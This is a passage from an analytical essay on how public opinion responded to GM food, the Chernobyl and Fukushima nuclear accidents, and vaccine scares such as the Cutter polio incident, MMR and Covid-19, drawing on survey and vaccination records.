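But BSE was overwhelmingly a British epidemic, and support for GM food held up better in Britain than in most countries. In 1996, a few months after the announcement, 52% of Britons with an opinion wanted to encourage GM food, more than in Germany or France. In 2010 Britain's 44% was the highest in the EU. Greek optimism fell from 70 in 1991 to 22 in 1996 and −33 in 1999, although Greece had found no BSE in its own cattle by then. BSE may have made Europeans more sensitive about food in general, but it doesn't explain which countries turned against GM food.

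Distrust of regulators may have helped to start the opposition to GM food, but it does not explain why the opposition lasted either. In a 1998 MORI poll, 36% of Britons and 70% of Americans trusted civil servants to tell the truth, according to Hallman. Within Europe, people who thought that government, industry and shops were doing a good job on biotechnology were also less likely to see risks in GM food. But by 2010 the balance of trust over distrust had risen by 62 points for the biotechnology industry since 1999, and by 23 points for national governments since 2005, according to Nanowerk. Support for GM food fell over both periods.

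European attitudes to biotechnology were worsening before the press campaign of 1999. The share of Europeans who expected biotechnology to make life worse rose from 11% in 1991 to 19% in 1996 and 23% in 1999, so two-thirds of the increase came before Dolly the sheep, Pusztai and "Frankenstein foods". In Britain, MORI found in June 1998, two months before Pusztai appeared on television, that 61% did not want to eat GM food, 8 points more than in 1996.

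The best-known comparison of European and American coverage is *Worlds apart?*, which Gaskell, Bauer and colleagues published in *Science* in 1999. One bibliographic index lists the paper as retracted. The record at the London School of Economics, where Gaskell worked, has no retraction notice, but university records aren't always up to date, so it is safer not to rely heavily on the paper. According to The Irish Times' *Americans are `more positive' about GM foods than Europeans*, it found that between 1984 and 1996 European newspapers ran more stories about food biotechnology than the *Washington Post* and generally covered it more positively. The researchers suspected that Europeans were reacting to the number of stories rather than their content, an effect Kasperson and colleagues had warned of. However, one American newspaper is a weak basis for comparison.

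Campaigners had more success in Europe. According to Hallman, they persuaded respected outsiders such as Prince Charles, the British Medical Association and the National Farmers Union to urge caution, whereas American opponents mostly filed lawsuits. Gaskell suggests that an intensive national campaign in Greece, which led to supermarket boycotts, may explain the collapse of support there. The campaign probably contributed, but Greek optimism about biotechnology had been falling since 1991. British supermarkets withdrew GM products mainly to keep up with their competitors, but shoppers took this as proof of a danger they already suspected, as one told Gaskell's researchers.

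Farming may also help explain why American and European attitudes differ. An article in Choices, a magazine on farm policy, notes that American farms are physically and psychologically far from where most people live, so Americans may care less what happens on them. But Canadian farms are equally remote, and Canadians viewed GM food in 2005 much as Europeans did. The Canadian result also counts against explanations based on BSE or the European press, so the American public may be the exception that needs explaining.

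No single explanation fits all the countries. The timing suggests that unease about biotechnology was growing before GM food arrived, and that unlabelled imports gave people something specific to worry about. Campaigners, newspapers and supermarkets then made the issue hard to ignore, and because GM food offered people no benefit, they had little reason to resist the criticism.

### Surveys since 2019 and gene-edited crops

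The Commission's series on biotechnology ended in 2010, and nobody has since repeated its question on whether GM food should be encouraged across Europe. Ichim nevertheless argues that Europeans have become more favourable. In surveys for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), 63% were worried about GM ingredients in 2005 and 66% in 2010, but only 27% in 2019. The Genetic Literacy Project, a site that favours biotechnology, cites the 2019 figure as proof that hostility to GM food is a myth.

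Most of that fall is probably an effect of the questionnaire. In 2010 GM ingredients ranked sixth of 17 risks, so at least five others must have worried 66% or more of the public. In 2019 the most common concern, antibiotics and hormones in meat, reached only 44%. Either Europeans had become less worried about food in general, or the percentages were lower because people now chose their main concerns from a list. The rank of GM ingredients is a fairer comparison, and it barely changed, from seventh of 14 risks in 2005 to eighth of 15 in 2019.

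A question that asks people to pick their main worries measures how much an issue is on their minds more than whether they approve of it. The share of Europeans who picked GM crops as a main environmental worry fell from 30% in 2002 to 19% in 2011, while support for GM food was also falling. Europeans seem to have kept disliking GM food while thinking about it less.

Gene editing, which can change a plant's own DNA without adding a gene from another species, has attracted little attention so far. In 2019, 22% of Europeans had heard of it and 4% named it as a concern, according to the Genetic Literacy Project. Ingredients Network, a trade publication, reports that 9% named it in EFSA (2025), a survey of 26,374 people in March and April 2025. Respondents chose from topics they recognised, so the rise may only mean that more people had heard of it.

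According to GMWatch, an Ipsos poll commissioned by the Greens in the European Parliament found that 68% of people who had heard of the new genetic modification techniques wanted labels on the resulting food. Many people who would happily buy such food may still want it labelled, so wanting a label doesn't necessarily mean opposing the product.

Norwegians, who live outside the EU, gave the most favorable answers. *Public perception of plant gene technologies worldwide* reports a spring 2020 survey of 2,016 people for the Norwegian Biotechnology Advisory Board, in which 68% were positive about gene editing to reduce pesticide use and crop losses, and 65% about using it to adapt crops to the climate. Attitudes depended heavily on the purpose, according to *Sustainable use of CRISPR/Cas in fish aquaculture*. In 2010, only 30% of Norwegians with an opinion wanted to encourage GM food, but that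 question didn't mention any such benefit. The surveys can't show whether Norwegians preferred the newer technique or were responding to the promise of fewer pesticides.

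## Surveys interrupted by an accident: Chernobyl and Fukushima

The Eurobarometers on biotechnology were two to five years apart, and even Cambridge's quarterly polls on nuclear power were weeks apart. A survey interrupted by an accident leaves a much shorter gap between the answers given before and after it. When the Fukushima accident began on 11 March 2011, interviewers for a large German survey were partway through that year's interviews. About half of the people in the later analysis had already answered, and the other half answered the same questions afterwards.

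### How the comparison works

Because nobody could schedule survey interviews around an unforeseen accident, the people interviewed before and after it should be alike in everything except having heard the news, almost as if they had been divided at random. The difference between their average answers estimates the effect of the accident. Researchers published comparisons of this kind as early as 1969, after the assassination of Martin Luther King. Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández, in *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*, reviewed more than 40 of them and set out the assumptions behind the method.

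One assumption in comparing interviews from before and after an accident is that, without the accident, the date of a person's interview would be unrelated to their opinions. This often fails because interviewers find pensioners at home on the first visit but have to call back repeatedly for people with jobs. In the 2014 round of the European Social Survey, people who needed more contact attempts were interviewed significantly later in 18 of 21 countries, and those who answered early were older and less educated. Field teams that finish one region before starting the next cause a similar problem. If workers dislike nuclear power more than pensioners do, opposition will seem to rise after an accident even if nobody has heard of it. An accident can also change who agrees to take part.

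The method also assumes that only the event separates the early answers from the late ones. But politicians and journalists react within hours, so the comparison also includes the effects of their reactions. Fukushima is a hard case because the accident followed an earthquake and tsunami that killed about 16,000 people. Three days after the earthquake, the German government, which had supported nuclear power, suspended its oldest reactors. Any "Fukushima effect" on Germans includes the effect of that change in policy.

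Researchers can check whether the people interviewed before and after the accident match in age, education and region. They can also limit the analysis to people who answered within a few days of the accident, though this leaves a smaller sample. A placebo test splits a survey at a date when nothing happened and should show no effect. In *Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs*, Frese (2026) ran more than 40 million placebo tests on surveys from 40 countries. The standard method found a false effect more than twice as often as the 5% it is supposed to allow. A result that only just passes the usual threshold is therefore weak evidence.

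### Germany in 2011 and 1986

The survey under way in Germany was the Socio-Economic Panel, which interviews the same 20,000 or so people every year. This helps with the problem of late respondents, because researchers can look up what the same people said a year earlier. Goebel, Krekel and colleagues (2014), in *Natural Disaster, Environmental Concerns, Well-Being and Policy Action*, followed 10,089 people who answered in both 2010 and 2011. The core of their calculation is:

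effect = (late₂₀₁₁ − late₂₀₁₀) − (early₂₀₁₁ − early₂₀₁₀)

"Late" is the share giving a certain answer among people interviewed on or after 11 March 2011, and "early" is the share among everyone else. If the late group is always more worried, the difference appears in both 2010 and 2011, and the subtraction removes it. Such differences do occur. In 2010, 32% of the people who would be interviewed after 30 May 2011 were very concerned about the environment, compared with 29% of the rest.

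Before the Fukushima accident, 28% of Germans said they were "very concerned" about environmental protection. The share rose by 6 to 7 percentage points afterwards. Few people seem to have put off their interviews, since interviewers completed 80 on the day of the accident and 81 on the previous Friday. The same calculation for 11 March 2010 and 11 March 2012 showed no such rise, and Germans' worries about jobs, health, crime and the economy did not change in 2011. These checks make it unlikely that the rise is one of Frese's false positives.

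The panel had no question about nuclear power, however. The share of Germans who wanted to phase it out completely rose from 62% in August 2010 to 71% just after the accident, but those figures come from separate polls seven months apart. In the panel, concern rose most among people who lived 50 to 80 kilometres from a nuclear plant, so they were probably thinking about German reactors as well as Japanese ones.

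Goebel and colleagues then applied the same method to Chernobyl, which struck while the 1986 interviews were under way.

| Share "very concerned" about the environment | Chernobyl, 1986 | Fukushima, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the accident | 40% | 28% |
| Rise soon afterwards | 10 to 12 points | 6 to 7 points |
| Later years | Still 4 to 10 points higher in 1987–89 | No significant difference in 2012 |

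The comparison with other years matters more for 1986, because interviewers had finished about 80% of their work before the reactor exploded, and the remaining respondents were those they reached late.

Concern lasted after Chernobyl but not after Fukushima. Goebel and colleagues attribute the difference to the German government's announcement on 30 May 2011 that it would close every nuclear plant. Concern had begun to ease about six weeks after Fukushima, and it dropped by a further 8 to 9 points after the announcement. The researchers argue that declining news coverage can't explain the drop, because a leading newspaper's coverage declined at almost the same rate after Chernobyl, when concern stayed high.

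The argument has two weaknesses. First, Chernobyl's fallout reached West Germany, where officials told people to wash their vegetables and keep children indoors when it rained, and that alone could have kept people worried for years. Second, concern in Switzerland was still high at the end of 2011, although the Swiss had also decided to phase out nuclear power. The announcement may well have calmed some Germans, but the evidence that the accident alarmed them is much stronger.

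### Asking the same people again

*Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl* (Verplanken, 1989) reports on a panel of Dutch people questioned two months before the accident and again one, six and nineteen months after it. Their attitudes to nuclear energy worsened in the first month and had partly recovered by the sixth, but at nineteen months they were more hostile than in any earlier round. A study that ended after six months would have missed this later decline.

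Changes in the Dutch participants' beliefs may explain why hostility returned. Immediately after Chernobyl, they thought a catastrophe at a Dutch plant was far more likely than before, and their estimates kept rising until the end of 1987. They did not doubt the benefits of nuclear energy at first, but came to think them less likely over time. Other events during those nineteen months could also have affected their opinions, so the panel is better evidence of how opinion changed than of why.

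*The stability of nuclear attitudes after Chernobyl* reports on a panel of 286 people who answered five times between December 1986 and October 1988. The group's average attitude was much steadier than the attitudes of the individuals in it, so people must have been changing their views in opposite directions. Supporters of nuclear power changed their views more than opponents did. Separate polls, which survey different people each time, could show a steady average even while individuals were changing their minds.

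Siegrist and Visschers (2013), in *Acceptance of nuclear power*, surveyed German-speaking Swiss by post in autumn 2010, in March 2011 just after the Fukushima accident, and again that October. Acceptance of nuclear power fell among the 463 people who answered all three times. People who return three questionnaires about energy may care more about it than others do, so the size of the fall may not apply to all Swiss. Siegrist, Sütterlin and Keller (2014), in *Why have some people changed their attitudes toward nuclear power*, used a telephone panel running from 15 months before the accident to 20 months after it to study supporters who had become opponents or undecided.

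In 2013 Swiss acceptance of nuclear energy was still below its pre-accident level. By then, according to *Risk Perception of Nuclear Energy After Fukushima*, the Swiss media were again covering its benefits about as much as before the accident, but they still paid close attention to its drawbacks.

### Why the same accident moved countries differently

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island gave the first sign that countries react differently. Afterward, opposition to nuclear power rose considerably in Canada and Sweden, hardly moved in Japan and West Germany and, if anything, fell in France, according to Resources. Yet 76% of the French called the accident serious or catastrophic, and only 13% thought France was immune from one like it. French opposition had been declining since 1977, and the accident did not stop the decline. The polls were worded differently and taken at different intervals,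 so they give only a rough picture.

The German sociologist Ortwin Renn proposed that the number of undecided people affects whether a shift in opinion lasts. He reports in *Public responses to Chernobyl* that in countries where most people had already taken sides in 1979, such as France and West Germany, opposition rose briefly and returned to its old level within a year. In Spain and Italy, where many people had no opinion, the public became more sceptical and stayed so. Renn compares a settled opinion to an inoculation. Poortinga and Pidgeon's survey on genetically modified food found a similar pattern, with bad news having the greatest effect on people with moderate views.

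Fallout from Chernobyl was also a physical cause of changes in opinion, and it affected some countries more than others. In West Germany, which was badly affected, support for the domestic nuclear programme fell from 52% in 1982 to 29% shortly after the accident, then recovered by nearly 10 points a year later. The earlier poll was four years old, so some of the fall may predate Chernobyl. Greece is a better test of Renn's idea because it received less fallout but had many undecided people, and opinion there changed dramatically.

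After Fukushima, researchers could compare many more countries. The polling network WIN-Gallup International surveyed 47 countries between 21 March and 10 April 2011. Latré, Perko and Thijssen (2017), in *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident*, analysed 23,331 respondents in 41 of them and found that support for nuclear energy fell from 51% to 46.5%. Support fell by 19 points in Iraq but did not fall in Spain.

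Kim and colleagues had earlier concluded from the same survey that support fell more in countries far from Japan. Latré and colleagues, using a model that accounts for each respondent's country, found that it fell more in countries close to Japan, but this result disappeared when they removed China, Hong Kong, South Korea and Vietnam. Support also fell further where new reactors were under construction, but not once they left out China and Russia. Press freedom and existing nuclear plants made no clear difference to the size of the fall. The remaining finding is a strong reaction in a few Asian countries, where people had reason to worry about radiation and several governments were expanding nuclear power.

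All these results rely on memory, because WIN-Gallup had no poll from before the accident. Its interviewers reminded people of the disaster and then asked what they used to think. Latré and colleagues acknowledge that this probably exaggerated the change. The Dutch panel gives another reason for caution, because the changes in attitude people reported were only weakly related to the changes Verplanken had recorded.

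Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues (2018), in *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe*, avoided relying on memory by collecting polls published between 1977 and 2016. They scored each one by the share of supporters among people with an opinion:

acceptance = % in favour / (% in favour + % opposed)

Renn's figures for Britain illustrate the acceptance score, which is support divided by the sum of support and opposition. In March 1986, 34% wanted more nuclear power and 53% wanted no new stations or the closure of existing ones, which gives a score of 34/87, or 0.39. In May, after Chernobyl, the figures were 18% and 75%, and the score fell to 18/93, or 0.19.

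The median fall across countries was 11 points after Three Mile Island, 33 after Chernobyl and 16.5 after Fukushima. In the United States, by contrast, Three Mile Island seems to have mattered more than Chernobyl. Internationally, the fall was larger after more severe accidents, but this does not refute Slovic's claim that people learn most from a first accident, because for most Europeans Chernobyl was the first accident whose fallout could reach them.

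The sizes of these changes are less reliable than their order. Bauer and colleagues mixed questions about nuclear energy in general, new plants and local plants, and kept the most favourable result for each year, so a country's score could change because pollsters had asked a different question. In Lithuania the balance of supporters over opponents went from plus 19 to minus 80, and it is hard to believe that an accident so far away caused such a large drop. Bauer and colleagues' statistical model, which compares each country with itself over several years, puts the average effect of Fukushima at about 9 points. Estimates of that effect range from under 5 points to over 16.

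Bauer and colleagues think that a country's memory of earlier nuclear accidents shapes its response to a new one. Among 11 countries with polls around both events, those that reacted strongly to Chernobyl also reacted strongly to Fukushima, with a correlation of 0.84. Support for nuclear power fell most in Italy both times. Memory is one possible reason, but a lasting feature of a country, such as a strong anti-nuclear movement, would produce the same pattern. They also tested whether growing enthusiasm for nuclear power before 2011 affected the reaction. It was associated with slightly smaller falls in support across 31 countries but larger falls in smaller sets of 23 and 11 countries, so that part of the theory is doubtful.

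People also differ in whether they think a foreign accident is relevant to their own reactors. Just after Fukushima, 70% of Germans believed a similar catastrophe could happen in Germany, although a safety review later found the same sequence of events virtually impossible there. Finns tended to distinguish their technology from Japan's, and acceptance in Finland fell by only 7 points, the least of the 11 countries. But in 1979 the French thought an accident could happen in France and still did not turn against nuclear power, so this belief is not enough by itself to cause opposition.

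### Japan and Britain

Both cross-national studies leave out Japan because its people lived through the Fukushima disaster and more than 150,000 had to leave their homes. Poortinga and colleagues (2013) compared Japan with Britain, using national surveys from before and after the accident. Both countries had been considering an ambitious expansion of nuclear power to cut carbon emissions. Support changed little in Britain but fell in Japan, where it had hardly moved after Three Mile Island.

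The British result contradicted a 2008 prediction by Pidgeon and colleagues that British support for new reactors "would change dramatically" after another major accident anywhere in the world, as Poortinga (2014) recalls. They thought that many Britons accepted nuclear power only reluctantly, as a way to limit climate change, and would abandon it at the first bad news. The prediction may have failed because people in Britain blamed the tsunami or Japanese conditions for the accident. Reluctant supporters may also have already taken the risk of an accident into account, and their reason for accepting nuclear power still applied in April 2011.

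## Records of what people did: vaccination

Nuclear accidents changed the opinions people gave interviewers, but few people can act on their opinion of a reactor. Parents can refuse a vaccine, and health officials count the children who get one, so researchers can compare what people said with what they did. The American polio vaccine is an especially useful case because the demonstrations of its success and its harm came fifteen days apart.

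### Two polls on polio, a year apart

More than 58,000 Americans caught polio in 1952, and only the atomic bomb frightened the public more, according to Mnookin's *The Panic Virus* (2011). The virologist Jonas Salk developed a vaccine from inactivated virus, and a field trial on schoolchildren began in late April 1954.

Gallup polled Americans in the first week of May, before anyone knew the result. It found that 53% expected the vaccine to succeed and only 4% expected it to fail. Another 33% weren't sure, and the remaining 10% didn't know about the vaccine. Among those who had heard of it, 60% said they would take it and 31% said they would not.

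On 12 April 1955 the epidemiologist Thomas Francis, who had analysed the trial, announced that the polio vaccine was safe and effective. It prevented 80–90% of paralytic cases, according to History of Vaccines' *Jonas Salk, MD*. Church bells rang, and the government licensed the vaccine the same day. Marist Poll's *Time Machine* reports that 84% told Gallup that month they planned to have their child vaccinated.

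The rise from 60% to 84% may not be due to the announcement alone, because the first question was about vaccinating the respondent and the second was about vaccinating a child. Most people thought of polio as a children's disease, so the figure for parents asked about their children might well have been near 84% in 1954 too. The trial result probably did persuade some of the 33% who had been unsure, but without a repeated question we can't tell how many.

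### The Cutter incident

Cutter Laboratories of Berkeley, California, one of six companies licensed to make the vaccine, failed to inactivate all the virus in some batches. By 26 April health officials knew of six children who had become paralysed after a Cutter shot, and the next day the Surgeon General, Leonard Scheele, told the company to recall its vaccine. On 7 May he recommended suspending the whole programme. Over four million inoculations had taken place by then, according to Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall, in *Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955*. Officials began releasing vaccine again on 13 May, under revised safety standards.

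Langmuir and colleagues, who ran the government's surveillance of the outbreak, attributed 204 polio cases to Cutter vaccine: 79 in vaccinated people, 105 in their families and 20 in the wider community. Three-quarters of the cases were paralytic, and 11 people died. Later accounts give much larger numbers because they include estimates of mild infections. Michigan Public's *Can't Help Falling In Love With A Vaccine* puts the number of children who caught polio from the vaccine at 40,000, and *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a review, puts it at 70,000. The smaller figures are more relevant to public opinion because parents in 1955 heard about the paralysed children.

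Officials handled the news badly. Scheele first said the recall did not mean the vaccine was faulty, but ten days later he stopped the programme. President Eisenhower suggested that scientists had taken shortcuts. "The nation is now badly scared," the *New York Times* reported, and Mnookin writes that elation had turned into mistrust.

### How scared were parents?

A survey that summer found much less fear than the newspapers reported. The National Opinion Research Center (NORC) at the University of Chicago was already planning long interviews about health when the vaccine became headline news, so it added a few questions about it. Interviewers spoke to 2,379 adults between June and August, and NORC published the results in *Public Attitudes Toward Polio Vaccine* (1956).

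People had followed the story. Asked who or what had delayed the vaccine, more than four in ten mentioned, unprompted, its possible danger or the need for more testing. Yet only 6% blamed Cutter and 9% the federal government, and about a third did not know whom to blame. Among parents of children under 18, 17% gave doubt or fear about the vaccine as a reason for not expecting a shot that year. About half of those, or 8% of all parents, seemed to have lost faith in it altogether. Most of the rest thought it might be safe later.

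Fear also declined during the survey. In interviews up to 18 June, 20% of parents gave a fearful answer, and the share fell steadily until late August. Among parents of children aged 6 to 9, who were first in line for the vaccine, 59% of those interviewed before 17 July said their child had had a shot or would have one that year, compared with 72% of those interviewed later. Part of that increase may be due to the later interviews including more people from big cities.

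Gallup's 84% from April came from asking parents what they planned, while NORC asked what they expected to happen that year, when vaccine was in short supply. About a quarter of all parents told NORC that their child was the wrong age, and another 10% said they couldn't get the vaccine. Many of these parents would have counted as willing in Gallup's poll, so the difference between the two polls doesn't show that Cutter put off a large share of parents.

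### What the vaccination figures show

Nobody knows exactly how far uptake fell in the summer of 1955. The government had stopped the programme and then rationed the vaccine, so a low number of shots in May or June is weak evidence of what parents wanted. The first national household survey of polio vaccination came in August 1957. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* states that vaccination rates dropped significantly across the world after the Cutter incident, but American records from the following years show no sign of lasting refusal.

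Sirken, in *National Participation Trends, 1955-61 in the Poliomyelitis Vaccination Program*, reports the results of five yearly surveys. By August 1957, more than four-fifths of children aged 5 to 14 had received at least one shot. The share among everyone under 20 was nearly three-quarters, and it rose to almost 90% by September 1961. So the 84% of April 1955 was a good forecast for children, despite the Cutter incident.

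The 60% figure from 1954 was a poor forecast of adult vaccination. By August 1957, about 30% of people aged 20 to 39 had received a shot, but only 5% of those aged 40 to 59 had. The older group then gained about 3 points a year, which would bring it to roughly 17% in 1961. Much of the shortfall came from the priority rules. In 1955 only first- and second-grade pupils had priority. It was not extended to everyone under 20 until July 1956, and people over 40 never received it.

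Once vaccine was plentiful, the rules were no longer the reason people went without. In *Poliomyelitis Vaccination* (February 1959), Surgeon General Burney wrote that about a third of preschool children had had no vaccine, although paralytic polio had increased in 1958. Many communities had offered the vaccine free or cheaply, but too few people took it. That April the head of the March of Dimes, the charity that had paid for Salk's work, complained that surplus vaccine was "spoiling on the shelves", according to Washburn Review's *People fail to take Salk vaccine shots*.

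People who stayed unvaccinated mostly thought they were unlikely to catch polio, or that it was mild in adults. Fear of another Cutter was not the main reason. Rosenstock, Derryberry and Carriger reviewed six studies in *Why People Fail to Seek Poliomyelitis Vaccination* and found that safety had worried people in 1954, at the time of the trial, but had largely ceased to matter by 1957. The vaccine's success had reduced the motive to take it. In one survey, 72% of young adults believed that the disease was nearly under control.

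Convenience and social pressure also mattered. In two Georgia communities, a larger share of Black than white residents took part in a vaccination programme. The shots were free and given at a health department that Black residents knew better, and more school buses ran there for Black children. Teachers and ministers urged people to go, and some teachers may have come close to coercion. Asking people whether they approved of the vaccine would not have predicted that difference. Nationally, uptake rose with family income among white Americans but not among nonwhite schoolchildren, according to Sirken and Brenner's *Poliomyelitis Vaccination*.

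### Did Cutter leave a scar?

The economists Fairley, Jones and Rosé, in *A Vaccination Scar*, suspect that the incident did lasting local damage. They compared places where at least one person had caught polio from a Cutter shot with places where nobody had. Between 1968 and 1978, counties with a Cutter case were about 19 percentage points more likely to record at least one flu death among children under five. Between 1996 and 1998, states with a Cutter case were about 18 percentage points more likely to report a vaccine-preventable childhood disease in any given month.

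This is weak evidence of mistrust. The study measured deaths and disease, not vaccination. American children did not routinely get flu shots in the 1970s, so parents refusing vaccines can hardly explain the flu deaths, and the study found no clear difference in deaths from the diseases that the standard childhood vaccines prevent. Populous places were also more likely to have had a Cutter case and to have at least one death from any given cause. Fairley and colleagues adjusted for population, but a simple adjustment may not remove the whole difference. Nationally, little of the fear survived. In a 1985 poll that Marist Poll cites, 3% of Americans named vaccine safety among their top three health risks.

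### Why confidence returned

Investigators found the cause within days and could remove it. They traced the cases, which clustered in California and Idaho, to one manufacturer. *Disease Detectives Called in to Solve Polio Scare*, an account on a US government site, credits this quick work with restoring confidence. The investigators' own agency has an interest in that explanation, but the timing supports it. Fearful answers in NORC's surveys declined during a summer in which officials cleared new supplies for use and no similar outbreak occurred.

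The other reason was polio itself. Between May and October 1955, polio paralysed about 21 in every 100,000 unvaccinated children aged 6 to 10 in upstate New York, and 4 in every 100,000 vaccinated children, according to Langmuir and colleagues. Time reported an official estimate that 401,000 children had received Cutter vaccine. Of those vaccinated, 61 became paralysed, or about 15 in every 100,000. The defective vaccine was therefore about as dangerous to the child who received it as one summer without any vaccine, but it also paralysed 97 relatives and other contacts. Parents did not have these figures in May, but they had seen polio every summer and could judge that the disease was the greater threat.

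A third explanation is that Americans felt the vaccine belonged to them because millions had given money for it. Stacey Stewart, president in 2021 of the March of Dimes, the charity that collected the money, told Michigan Public that people were so personally invested that "they continued to trust". NORC's survey gives this explanation little support. Only 23% of adults mentioned the charity or its fundraising when asked who had developed the vaccine, and parents who credited Salk or the charity were no more likely than others to expect their child to get a shot.

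### Whooping cough and MMR in Britain

Two British scares reduced vaccination for much longer than Cutter did, although neither involved proven harm on that scale. In 1974 doctors at a London children's hospital described 36 children who had developed serious brain illness after receiving a vaccine that included protection against whooping cough. Television and newspapers reported the story, and some doctors argued in public that the vaccine's risks exceeded its benefits. Vaccination coverage fell from about 80% of children to about 30% within a few years. Whooping cough cases rose from about 2,000 in 1972 to more than 65,000 in 1978, and another epidemic followed in the early 1980s. Vaccination coverage did not pass 90% until the early 1990s. A High Court judge concluded in 1988 that nobody had shown the vaccine could cause permanent brain damage.

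Parents reacted to a specific claim about the whooping cough vaccine. Uptake of the diphtheria and tetanus vaccines, which children could have without it, fell far less. A poll on trust in vaccines in general would not have shown this difference.

The second scare concerned MMR, the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. In February 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet* on twelve children with bowel disease and developmental disorders, and reported that the parents or doctors of eight of them connected the problems with MMR. Large studies found no link with autism, and the journal retracted the paper in 2010. The health service's annual figures for England show the share of children who had had MMR by their second birthday:

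| Year | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 1995–96 | 92% |
| 1997–98 | 91% |
| 1999–2000 | 88% |
| 2001–02 | 84% |
| 2003–04 | 80% |
| 2005–06 | 84% |
| 2007–08 | 85% |
| 2009–10 | 88% |
| 2011–12 | 91% |
| 2012–13 | 92% |

Vaccination coverage took six years to reach its lowest point and another nine to recover. More than half of the fall came after 2000–01, when the paper was three years old. In late 2001 reporters asked the prime minister, Tony Blair, whether his baby son had been vaccinated, and he declined to say. The timing of the fall fits Kasperson and colleagues' theory, in which news reports can change behaviour more than the original event does. The national figures can't prove that this happened, since they don't show which parents had followed the story.

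Cutter's polio vaccine killed 11 people and left many more paralysed, yet the fear faded in a few months, while a paper on twelve children affected the vaccination of a generation of British toddlers. One likely reason is that there was no bad batch of MMR to withdraw. If a vaccine supposedly harms a few children at random, officials can offer only statistics, which worried parents have to take on trust. Vaccination had also made measles and whooping cough rarer, so British parents in the 1970s and 1990s had less to fear from those diseases than American parents had from polio in 1955, while the risk from the vaccines seemed new. Epidemics of whooping cough probably helped bring parents back to vaccination.

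The falls in coverage are also a poor measure of how many people believed the claims. About four-fifths of English toddlers had MMR even in the worst year, including many whose parents must have had doubts. A poll could record those parents' worries, but the vaccination records show only that their children had the vaccine.

### Covid-19: willingness before the vaccine

Gallup has asked about willingness to take a new vaccine five times since 1954. The overall share of people willing hardly changed, but the gap between Democrats and Republicans grew.

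| Vaccine | Would take it | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polio, 1954 | 60% | 61% | 59% | 2 points |
| Asian flu, 1957 | 65% | 70% | 62% | 8 points |
| Smallpox, 2002 | 55% | 60% | 49% | 11 points |
| Swine flu, 2009 | 55% | 62% | 47% | 15 points |
| Covid-19, 2020 | 65% | 81% | 47% | 34 points |

The 1954 and 1957 figures leave out people who had not heard of the vaccine. Democrats were more willing every time, under three Republican presidents and one Democrat, so the gap does not simply reflect whose president was promoting the vaccine. The Covid-19 question described a free, government-approved vaccine, but that wording cannot explain the gap either, because supporters of both parties heard it.

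Other polls in August 2020 found less willingness to be vaccinated. AP-NORC found that 46% planned to get a Covid-19 vaccine, about a quarter would refuse and 29% were unsure. Gallup, which reported no unsure group, found 65% willing. Undecided people probably account for most of the 19-point difference.

Pfizer and BioNTech announced on 9 November 2020 that their Covid-19 vaccine worked, and Moderna followed a week later. Gallup found that 50% of Americans were willing to be vaccinated in September, 58% in a poll that ended on 1 November, and 63% later that month. Of the 13-point increase, 8 points came before the companies announced their results, and the other 5 are only slightly more than chance would often produce. The results may have helped, though willingness was already recovering from a slump during the election campaign.

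### Covid-19: what people did

Far more people took the vaccine than had said they would. When the US government stopped its regular counts in May 2023, about 81% of residents had received at least one dose and about 70% had completed the first course. The first-dose figure is probably a little too high, because some second doses were recorded as first ones.

Vaccination rates exceeded stated intentions by similar amounts in both parties. In September 2021 Gallup found that 92% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans had had a shot, compared with the 81% and 47% who had been willing a year earlier. Polls taken before the vaccine existed therefore underestimated uptake but closely predicted the gap between the parties, which was 34 points in intentions and 36 in vaccinations.

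Several factors besides opinion increased uptake. The vaccine was free and available at pharmacies everywhere, the disease was killing thousands of Americans a week, and many employers required vaccination. People can comply with a requirement they oppose. In a December 2020 ABC News/Ipsos poll, 61% of respondents said states should not make vaccination mandatory for people returning to work, according to Marist Poll.

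The Covid-19 campaign also had a safety scare, though a smaller one than Cutter. On 13 April 2021 American regulators paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine for ten days after six cases of a rare clotting disorder, one of them fatal, among 6.8 million doses. Daily vaccinations in the country peaked that same week and then fell. By early May more than 44% of residents had had a dose, and the historian David Oshinsky called them "the low-hanging fruit" in his interview with Michigan Public. The rate would have fallen anyway as fewer eager people were left to vaccinate, so we can't tell from the records alone how much the pause contributed.

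Uptake later fell sharply without any new scare. In the 2024–25 season, only about 23% of American adults got the updated Covid-19 shot. As with polio in 1958, most people no longer seemed to think they were in much danger, and few employers still required the vaccine.

### Childhood vaccination in the United States since the pandemic

American support for childhood vaccination has fallen much faster than vaccination rates. In 2001, 64% of Americans told Gallup it was extremely important for parents to have their children vaccinated. That share was 58% in 2019 and 40% in 2024. From roughly 2019 to the 2024–25 school year, the share of children starting kindergarten with both doses of the MMR vaccine fell from about 95% to 92.5%.

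School entry rules probably account for much of the difference. Parents who have become less favorable toward vaccines must still have their children vaccinated or get a formal exemption. In 2024–25, about 3.6% of kindergartners had an exemption from at least one vaccine, a record. Some parents who no longer call vaccination "extremely important" may also still think it important enough to vaccinate their children.

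Small falls in coverage matter more for measles than for most diseases, because the virus spreads so easily that about 95% of people need to be immune to stop an outbreak. The United States recorded more than 2,000 measles cases in 2025, the most in over thirty years, beginning with a large outbreak in Texas. Coverage in some communities is far below the national average.

School vaccination rules depend on public opinion. In late 2025, 69% of Americans told Pew that healthy children should have to be vaccinated to attend public school, down from 82% in 2019. Among Republicans, support fell from 79% to about half. If states relax their requirements in response, many parents who now vaccinate their children because they have to could stop, and coverage could fall much faster than it has so far.

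## Records of what people did: organ transplants and donation

Vaccination counts are evidence about parents, because parents decide whether a child gets a vaccine. But an organ transplant requires a surgeon willing to operate, a patient willing to take the risk and, usually, a bereaved family willing to give up a relative's organs, so a fall in the number of operations may be due to any of them. Surgeons rushed to try heart transplants in 1968, had almost given them up by 1970 and took them up again in the 1980s. Surveys from those years help to show whether the public changed its mind as well.

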